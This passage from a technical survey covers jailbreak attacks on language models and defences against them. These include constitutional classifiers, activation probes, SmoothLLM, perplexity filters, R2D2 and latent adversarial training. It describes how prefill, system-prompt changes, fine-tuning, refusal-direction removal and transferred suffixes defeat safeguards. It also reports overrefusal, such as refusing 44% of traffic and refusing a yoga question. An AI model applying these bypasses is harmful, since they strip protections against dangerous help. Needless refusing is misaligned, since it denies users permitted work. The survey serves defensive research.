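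$t_{1:j}$ stands for the first $j$ tokens of the answer, $z$ is the filter's raw score, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal. The developers therefore began by training on a separate estimate at every token and gradually moved to the maximum.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered up to $15,000 for each report. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. No participant answered more than six at full detail, even when all of their reports were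 combined. Many of the best results came from exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that touched on enough of the expected points.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed the problem, because it had correctly flagged the answer and the error was in the surrounding software.

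The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product. The team then trained filters that needed less computation, covered only chemical weapons, and had a longer list of permitted content. Jailbreaks of kinds withheld from training succeeded 86% of the time without these filters and less than 5% of the time with them. The filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. However, these jailbreaks came from a prepared collection. The bounty participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never attacked this later version.

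### Judging the answer together with the question

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers spread a harmful request across innocent-looking material that the input filter let through. Others got the model to write answers that seem harmless without the question, so a filter that checks only the answer cannot detect them. Both methods also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but 32.3% and 49% under two disguises that combined these methods. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two disguises, because it suggested that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

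An "exchange classifier", which scores the answer in the context of the request, replaced the separate filters. It took more compute, so a lighter check was added that runs on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The lighter check can be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

In the final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the guarded model computes anyway. By the paper's estimate, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters, against roughly 8 billion for a small external classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the system then combines their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This combination worked better than two external classifiers because the probe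 and the classifier shared fewer mistakes.

The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older filters | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
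| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few high-risk jailbreaks were found. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although the authors argue that the filters matter far more than the model.

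People have tested the final system, and its refusal rate is tolerable. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and much effort. McKenzie and colleagues had warned that time-limited human testing can badly overestimate security. Such results are better read as estimates of how much work a jailbreak takes than as proof that none exists.

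*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran on four leading models in July 2026 to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred, so limiting attackers to an interface doesn't make a model secure.

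The probe lets the defender use information from the model's activations, but the system has been shown to be robust only against attackers who send text. An attacker who could change the activations could also change the values the probe adds up. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers got around monitors of this kind.

### Why the protection ends when the weights are public

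A downloaded copy of a model runs without the provider's filters, rate limits and bans. A developer can publish its classifiers alongside the weights, but users don't have to run them. Users can also leave out a probe without changing the model's answers, because the probe only measures activations.

Only the model's own safety training remains, and experiments by Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may provide little of the protection. The 86% success rate in their chemical-weapons test was for the safety-trained model without filters. They also tested a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, adding one safeguard at a time. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training lowered this to about 14%, adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and using both filters lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants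 had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. If Anthropic had published that model's weights, attackers would have faced the version with safety training but no filters, which gave harmful answers to about 14% of the prompts.

A provider can also repair a hosted system: when Cunningham and colleagues found weaknesses in the older filters, Anthropic could replace them on its own servers. In *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) stress that nobody can patch copies already in circulation. A jailbreak that works on such a copy will keep working. CTC Sentinel also discusses "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models from which somebody has removed the refusals altogether.

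Some safeguards are built into a model's weights, so they remain when someone downloads it. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026 with a plan to publish the weights. Users can't simply leave out this safeguard as they can a filter, but they may be able to restore the abilities by fine-tuning the downloaded weights.

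### How much access an API gives

Model APIs often offer more than a chat window does. Depending on the provider, customers may be able to see output probabilities, write the system prompt, begin the model's answer or fine-tune the model. Each feature has legitimate uses but also gives an attacker more access than many papers assume when they treat "API access" as the weakest form, in which the attacker types a message and reads a reply.

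Attackers who can see a model's output probabilities can use them to search automatically for token strings that jailbreak it. Wang and colleagues could run such a search on OpenAI's models but not on Anthropic's, whose interface did not supply the probabilities. The search succeeded every time against one version of GPT-3.5. The team had fine-tuned three variants of that model to refuse 3,725 known attacks, each with a different balance between safety and usefulness. Against these variants, the search succeeded on 97%, 51% and 0% of attempts, while handwritten requests succeeded on 10%, 50% and 60%, respectively. The variant most resistant to the search was therefore the most vulnerable to handwritten requests. The samples were small, but they show that robustness may not carry over even between two attacks that both reach the model as ordinary text.

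The system prompt is meant for the companies that build products on a hosted model. A shop may tell its assistant to be cheerful, or a law firm may want a formal tone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested whether such harmless instructions affect safety. They used three attack methods to prepare jailbreak prompts for seven open-weight models without a special system prompt. They then sent the same jailbreak prompts again with system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted.

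For Llama-2-7B, a system prompt describing a conscientious character raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. It raised another's by four percentage points and left the third unchanged. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the jailbreak more successful than it was with none. Some personalities lowered success rates, and for Llama-3.1-8B one attack fell from 54% to as low as 2%. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any system prompt, so a test without jailbreaks would have missed these differences.

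Park and colleagues also tried 15 role descriptions of the kind users share with each other. The starting ASR was 14%, and the role descriptions changed it by between −10 and +50 percentage points. They trace the effect to the model's activations. Earlier research had found a direction in activation space associated with refusing, and a prompt's position along it strongly predicted whether the jailbreak would work. An ordinary system prompt can shift that position, which may be why it changes the outcome of an unmodified attack.

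The experiment used fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, without filters, so the size of the effect may not apply to current hosted systems. But it shows a problem with reporting one ASR per model. A company that writes a new system prompt is using a configuration that the developer may never have tested. An attacker who controls the system prompt can exploit this deliberately by trying several prompts and keeping the most useful one.

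With prefill, the user writes the start of the model's response, and the model continues as if it had generated those words itself. Developers use this to get answers in a fixed format. But refusals usually come in the opening words, so an attacker who writes those words can skip the point where the model would normally refuse.

FAR.AI tested prefill on Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, about two weeks after the model's launch. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they began its answer with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. Prefill doesn't directly change the weights or activations, and the attacker needs no gradients.

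The comparison is between prefill and no attack, so it doesn't measure how much prefill adds to a good text jailbreak. The earlier test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted attacks by the access they needed, all through the company's official API. The model refused every direct request. An attack using only the user's message succeeded every time, one that also used the system prompt succeeded on 99.6% of requests, and so did one that added prefill. Because the user-message attack already succeeded every time, wider access could not raise the success rate. That attack was also the quickest, taking about 15 minutes, because it reused a public jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without changes. The prefill attack took about two and a half hours.

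A provider can remove prefill from its API, or keep it and filter the output. Neither helps once the weights are public, because anyone running the model themselves controls the text it continues. Any realistic attacker of an open-weight model therefore has at least prefill access.

Fine-tuning services widen access the most, because they let customers change the weights. A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning could weaken the safeguards of the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Providers can inspect the uploaded examples, but *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking them one at a time cannot reliably stop such attacks, because each example can be harmless on its own.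 External filters remain in place after fine-tuning, because they are separate from the model's weights. A probe may be less dependable, because its developer fitted it to the original model's activations.

### When the attacker knows the base model

Many hosted services run a fine-tuned version of a model whose original weights are public. Attackers who know which model it is can study the original with full access on their own hardware, even though the service accepts only text. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) examine this situation for an attacker who cannot query the hosted model while preparing the attack and knows nothing about the data or settings used for fine-tuning.

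In one study, researchers optimised jailbreak prompts on several open models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts worked best on fine-tuned versions of the model they were optimised on, and considerably worse on versions of unrelated models. The researchers counted a transfer only if the prompt succeeded on both the original and the fine-tuned model, which excludes prompts that work only on the fine-tuned version. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that soft prompts transferred easily between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. Fine-tuning for a business task apparently preserves much of the original model's behaviour, including its weaknesses.

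When a hosted model is built on an open one, the provider has a harder time detecting attackers. Rate limits, bans and logs work against people who experiment on the hosted system, because their repeated failures reveal them. An attacker who experiments on the open model makes all the failed attempts in private, and the provider may see only the finished prompt. That prompt may also work against other companies' products built on the same model, including future ones.

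The attack still has to get past any filters the service uses, but Tan and colleagues leave these out of their threat model. They found that the original model's activations differ between prompts that transfer and prompts that don't, and they propose a defence based on this difference. It reduced transfer while preserving the fine-tuned model's usefulness. A company could also keep its choice of base model secret, but that protects it only until somebody identifies the model.

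## Defences against optimised token strings

The classifiers around hosted models judge what a request or an answer is about, while an older group of defences looks for signs of one particular attack. In this attack, a string of tokens is added to a harmful request, usually at the end. A program chooses the tokens to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to decide which tokens to replace, so whoever runs it needs the weights of the target model or a similar one. The resulting suffix is typically a jumble of word fragments and symbols.

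Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reports that GCG with its usual settings took 1.8 hours and about 256,000 queries to find each suffix. PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and revises fluent prompts aimed at another, took 34 seconds. Three well-known defences depend on features of GCG's strings. Perplexity filters need the strings to look unnatural, SmoothLLM needs them to stop working when a few characters change, and R2D2 needs them to resemble strings that the developer can find during training.

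### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gave each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. For a jumble in which every token had a probability of 1 in 5,000, it would be 5,000. The filter blocks any prompt above a threshold. Robey set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in the test set, so the filter let all of those through and left them to the model's own safety training.

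Such a filter has little effect on how well models follow harmless instructions. In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), it lowered the scores of three open-weight models by at most 3.5 percentage points. But it does not protect against harmful prompts written in fluent prose.

### SmoothLLM and its guarantee

Robey and three co-authors introduced the second defence in *SmoothLLM* (2023). It relies on the observation that changing a small share of the characters in a GCG suffix usually makes it fail. The defence makes $N$ copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes $q$ per cent of the characters in each copy, and runs all the copies through the model. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the defence returns one of the answers with the majority label. Answering each request therefore takes about $N$ times as much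 compute.

The guarantee needs an assumption about the attack. A suffix is *k-unstable* if the jailbreak fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters have changed. Let the prompt have $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and let the defence change $M$ characters per copy. If every replacement differs from the original character, the probability that a copy is harmless is the probability that at least $k$ of the changes land in the suffix:

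$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

The published version also allows for a random replacement that happens to match the original. The vote blocks the attack if at least half of the copies are harmless, which has the probability

$$\mathrm{DSP}=\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

Suppose a very short prompt has 20 characters, 10 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 4 characters per copy. If two changes are enough to break the suffix, $\alpha$ is about 0.71, and the defence success probability (DSP) is 71% with one copy, 85% with five and 96% with ten. If breaking the suffix takes three changes, $\alpha$ falls to 0.29. Ten copies then stop the attack only 14% of the time, less often than one copy would, because the vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely.

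SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only fragile suffixes, and the attacker chooses the suffix. It is weaker than the guarantee adversarial training aims for, which covers every change in a perturbation set.

The assumption also fails for many real suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed more and more characters in attacks on two seven-billion-parameter models. Success rates declined gradually and levelled off above zero. They therefore replace $k$-instability with a milder condition, under which an attack survives $k$ or more changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee for ten copies in the example falls from 96% to 89%.

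One of their fitted curves gives a success rate of 9.7% after ten changes, so they set $\varepsilon=0.10$. However, the condition applies to a single suffix, and the curve averages over many. If one suffix in ten survived every change and the other nine survived none, the average would also be 10%, but the defence would not stop the tenth suffix however many copies it used.

In Robey's own tests, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model, and on 51% of those to Llama 2 when neither model was defended. When the defence used more than six copies of each prompt and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1%. Scrambling the prompts also worsens answers to harmless questions. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% at $q=5$ and $N=20$. Lin and colleagues found a much larger loss on their instruction-following test,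 where Vicuna's score fell from 47.0% to 24.0%.

### Training against strings that keep changing

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) changes the model's weights through adversarial training against token strings found by a GCG-style search. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it alongside a benchmark that compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences.

Let $x$ be a harmful request with its optimised string, $t$ the compliant opening that the search tries to produce, and $r$ a standard refusal. The loss is

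$$L=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)+L_{SFT}$$

The first term, the "away" loss, grows as the compliant opening becomes more likely. It is about 2.3 when that opening has a probability of 90% and 0.1 when the probability is 10%. The second, the "toward" loss, falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The third is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which should keep the model useful.

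The search takes most of the compute. At 1.8 hours per suffix, finding a thousand new suffixes would occupy one processor for 75 days, and they would be out of date as soon as training changed the weights. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of strings and improves them a little at a time as the model changes. This makes the method practical, but each search is much shorter than one a determined attacker would run.

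In 2024, *HarmBench* reported that R2D2 gave the best robustness to GCG of any defence at the time and also improved robustness to a wide range of other attacks. It found no attack or defence that was effective in all cases.

### Nonsense suffixes and fluent prompts

Robey compared the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM on 100 harmful requests, using GCG suffixes and fluent prompts generated with PAIR. The table shows the share of requests for which each attack succeeded. The suffixes used on the two GPT models were optimised on Vicuna, because GCG needs access to a model's weights.

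| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | None | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | Perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Fluent prompt (PAIR) | None | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| Fluent prompt (PAIR) | Perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| Fluent prompt (PAIR) | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

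On Vicuna the perplexity filter stopped 95% of the successful suffixes but only 8% of the successful fluent prompts. SmoothLLM stopped 91% and 56%. GPT-3.5 is a partial exception, since the filter also cut the fluent attack there by two thirds. The Llama 2 column says little because both attacks mostly failed without any defence. (GCG's 51% against Llama 2 in the SmoothLLM experiments came from an easier set of requests and a more lenient judge.)

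SmoothLLM's measured success against fluent prompts also depends on which model judges the answers. The table uses Llama Guard, which is trained to recognise harmful content. A later chapter of the thesis uses Llama-3-70B, and there SmoothLLM lowers PAIR's success rate on Vicuna only from 69% to 55%, while the perplexity filter leaves it at 69%.

The perplexity filter also misses some optimised strings, so its assumption fits GCG suffixes but not every string that a program has optimised. One attack in the thesis combines a handwritten template with a string found by random search, guided only by output probabilities. The filter reduced the attack's success rate from 89% to 88% on Vicuna and from 90% to 73% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced it to 68% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2.

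All of these were static tests, with prompts prepared against undefended models, and Robey calls this possibly the simplest type of evaluation.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

An attacker cannot compute gradients through SmoothLLM's random character changes. Robey et al. therefore built a stand-in that adds noise to tokens instead of characters, optimised suffixes against it and used them on the real defence. These suffixes worked no better than ones optimised against the undefended model. The result is only weak evidence of robustness, as the image defences with masked gradients showed, and it does not establish what an attacker could do with fluent prompts.

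Lin and colleagues tested that by letting PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, another attack that produces fluent prompts, adapt to each defence. On Vicuna with SmoothLLM, adaptive PAIR succeeded on 63% of requests, compared with 55% for static PAIR and 69% with no defence. On Qwen2.5, the adaptive rate was 29% with SmoothLLM and 31% with no defence. SmoothLLM therefore stopped very few of these attacks. The perplexity filter stopped none, and the attacker hardly needed to adapt to it because PAIR's static prompts already passed it.

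The same paper proposes a defence that also relies on jailbreaks being fragile. It searches for a small change to the prompt's embeddings that makes the model refuse, and treats the prompt as a jailbreak if it finds one. In the inventors' own tests, adaptive PAIR succeeded on at most 4% of requests against this defence, but adaptive AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 17% to 33%, depending on the model. Jailbreaks in fluent prose may therefore be fragile too, though random typing errors are a poor way to break them.

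*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (2026) retested R2D2 with the kind of attack it was built to stop. It applied the method to a seven-billion-parameter model and measured the model's robustness at several points in training. Early on, attacks from a fixed collection never succeeded, but the model also refused harmless requests more often than at any other point and failed a check of its usefulness. As training continued, the model became more useful again, and GCG attacks optimised against it succeeded on 41.5% of requests at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. These adaptive tests were few, but they suggest that part of the early robustness came from refusing too much.

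Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest set of adaptive tests, covering 12 defences. None of these is a perplexity filter, SmoothLLM or R2D2, so the results bear on those three only by analogy. Attackers had a large computing budget and one of three kinds of access: everything inside the model, its output scores, or only its answers. Many of the defences protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model processes. Against two of these, which mark or repeat the trusted text, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time.

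RPO is closer to R2D2, in that its developers use gradients to optimise a protective piece of text against previously generated attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke it on 96% of requests with a gradient-based attack and on 98% with a model trained by trial and error to write prompts. They also tested four stand-alone detectors, which, like perplexity filters, screen text before the model acts on it. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.

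Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even when their access stays the same. MELON, a prompt-injection defence, runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and looks for suspicious repetitions. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON works, and 95% of the time when the attacker had its full description. On a selected subset of the tests, human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, compared with 69% for the automated search.

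Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not protect against new ones. They read the earlier work on images as showing that only training that optimises attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training. R2D2 optimises its attacks in the loop, which gives some reason to expect protection against token strings but none to expect it against fluent prompts.

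### Suffixes that work on one model only

Early reports suggested that GCG suffixes transferred widely between models. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They optimised each suffix for up to 24 hours on 25 harmful requests, and counted only the increase in harmful answers compared with the same requests without a suffix.

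Transfer was poor and inconsistent. The suffixes came from the groups of models that had worked best in the original study, but they had almost no effect on the six models trained by preference optimisation. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, or scores for the model's own answers, to make the preferred answers more likely. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the same requests and judge, they obtained similar figures for the models it had covered. They attribute their different conclusion to their wider choice of models.

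Preference-optimised models were also more robust when the attacker had their weights. Suffixes optimised directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. After 100 search steps, two of the preference-optimised models had given no additional harmful answers, while the rate for several models fine-tuned only on example answers had risen by 40 points or more. Some of these fine-tuned models refused plainly worded harmful requests about as reliably as the preference-optimised ones, so they would have looked equally safe in a test without suffixes.

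It is less clear that preference optimisation itself causes the difference. The six models were also trained on different data from the others, and human attackers had tested several of them extensively. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained the same small model on the same data by both methods, and the two versions were about equally vulnerable. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small. They also don't claim that no transferable suffix exists, since two of their three searches on the larger Llama 2 model had only failed to find one within 24 hours.

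Other attacks succeed far more often on at least one of the preference-optimised models, the smaller Llama 2. When Lin and colleagues attacked it without any added defence, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests and PAIR on none, but AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 31%, the template with a randomly searched string on 90%, and an attack that fills the prompt with example conversations on 98%. The random search was far more successful than GCG even though it needs less access, only output probabilities rather than gradients. GCG's low score reflects the limits of its search as much as the model's robustness. For the Gemma and Starling models, the other preference-optimised families in the study, robustness to GCG suffixes likewise doesn't establish robustness to other text.

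A text-level defence can therefore fail when the attacker switches methods without gaining any more access. The success rate of the strongest attack in a set shows this better than that of the attack the defence was built to stop. Lin and colleagues ran the same five attacks on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter lowered GCG's success from 80% to 3%, but it lowered the strongest attack's success only from 95% to 92%. With the filter, the strongest attack's success was unchanged at 98% on Llama 2 and 91% on Qwen2.5. With SmoothLLM, the strongest attack succeeded on 68%, 84% and 72% of requests on the three models respectively, even though these attacks were static.

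## Defences trained on embeddings and activations

R2D2 uses most of its compute to search for strings, and the search is slow because tokens are discrete. A token can't be changed by a small amount, so the search can use gradients only to shortlist promising replacements, and must then run the model on many candidates to see which work. Embeddings and activations are made of continuous values, so the search can follow the gradient directly, making a small useful change to every value at once.

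Xhonneux and colleagues compared the computation that R2D2 and their embedding-level method need by counting forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. R2D2 needs 2,570 passes to produce one adversarial example, and their method needs 20. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with their method. At that speed, a developer can generate new attacks against the current weights for every training batch instead of maintaining a pool of adversarial strings.

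The simulated attacker in this kind of training can change a model's embeddings or activations directly, which a chat user cannot do. Most developers of these methods accept the mismatch because they use such changes as a stand-in for text attacks that takes less compute. As a result, several papers train a model against changes to embeddings or activations but test it only against text attacks.

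### Small changes to each token's embedding

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, starts from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always the same one-sentence refusal. The simulated attacker takes ten gradient steps, each of which makes $\hat y$ more likely, and may not move any token's embedding further than the radius $\epsilon$. The training then adjusts the weights to reduce

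$$L=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where $\delta$ is the change that the attacker found, and $x_u$ and $y_u$ are a harmless request and a helpful answer to it. The first two terms are the "toward" and "away" losses familiar from R2D2, and the third keeps the model useful.

CAT's away loss has a different form from R2D2's, which is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer. When $p$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, R2D2's term improves by only 0.009, so it does little to drive $p$ lower. CAT's term improves by 2.3 and would keep improving without limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to stop training from over-optimising it. With R2D2's version, they could not find a model that was both robust and of some use.

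Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless training data. It compares the model under attack with the original model, whose weights $\theta_0$ stay fixed and which receives the request unaltered:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is smallest at $h=2$. There, the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one under attack are about 7.4 times those in the original model without an attack. Because the target is finite, training doesn't push the model to refuse everything.

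Fine-tuning the small model Gemma with CAPO did not improve robustness when the team left out the simulated attacks. A single large gradient step per example worked about as well as ten small ones, though it reduced usefulness slightly more. A larger radius made the model more robust but less useful.

Xhonneux and colleagues declare a threat model of text attacks. They asked whether training on changes to embeddings protects a model against adversarial strings and rewritten prompts, and they report attack success rates only for those attacks. For embedding attacks, they report only that the loss has a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG across versions of Gemma. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of about four models. The correlation doesn't show how often an embedding attack would have obtained a harmful answer.

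### Changes inside the layers

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the simulated attack to later layers of the model. These layers represent more abstract features than embeddings do, and a change to one abstract feature might have the same effect as many different prompts. The team hoped that training against such changes would remove the mechanisms that produce harmful answers, which ordinary fine-tuning tends to suppress instead.

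The attacker in latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. In the jailbreak experiments, it made changes at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. A gradient search optimised the four changes together, with a separate limit on the L2 norm of each. The attacker could change the residual stream only at the prompt's token positions, because the attacker and the defender train on different answers to the same prompt.

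If $c$ is the harmless answer and $r$ the harmful one, the two sides minimise

$$L_{attack}=-\log P(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

$$L_{defence}=-\log P(c\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(r\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The attacker's and defender's formulas are identical except that the answers are swapped. The defender also adds a term for harmless requests, computed without any attack. For Llama 3, this term penalises the model when its token probabilities differ from the original model's.

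Earlier versions of LAT were untargeted, so the attacker only tried to prevent the desired answer. A model can fail to refuse by producing nonsense, so this attacker may never find the harmful behaviour. In the targeted version, the attacker looks for a specific harmful answer, and the resulting models were much more resistant to GCG and prefill attacks. The main jailbreak defence combined attacks on the embeddings with attacks on four layers. It took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

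Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that make a model behave harmfully. Training against a trigger normally requires knowing it, but an attacker who can change the model's activations (a latent attack) can produce the harmful behaviour without the phrase. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one backdoored model, the average score with the trigger present was −6.95 initially, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after preference training with latent attacks. Neither kind of training used the trigger.

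The jailbreak tests used direct requests, text attacks and prefill. The paper reports no attacks on the finished models' embeddings or activations, although it calls such attacks a promising way to evaluate models. It therefore doesn't show how well LAT withstands the type of attack it trains on, let alone a longer search or one at other layers. The paper says its results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes harmful mechanisms. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of layers, radius and data.

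### The refusal direction

CAT and LAT both search for a harmful change. Research into how models refuse suggested a way to obtain one without searching. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. If $\mu$ is the average activation for the harmful ones and $\nu$ the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

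$$r=\mu-\nu,\qquad \hat r=\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

where $\hat r$ is the same vector scaled to length one. Removing the direction from an activation $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)$$

In two dimensions, with $\hat r=(1,0)$, the activation $(3,2)$ becomes $(0,2)$. The second number, which stands for everything else the model has computed, doesn't change.

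In all 13 models, removing one such direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Someone with the weights can make this change to activations permanent, because one simple edit to the weights has exactly the same effect on every computation. For this attack, activation access and weight access therefore differ little. Arditi and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B, edited this way, gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Anyone running the model can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

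Later studies suggest that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them distinct, though refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals for lack of ability. Steering a model along any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but other components of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction. A defence that withstands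 the removal of one direction may therefore still fail against a different change to the activations.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

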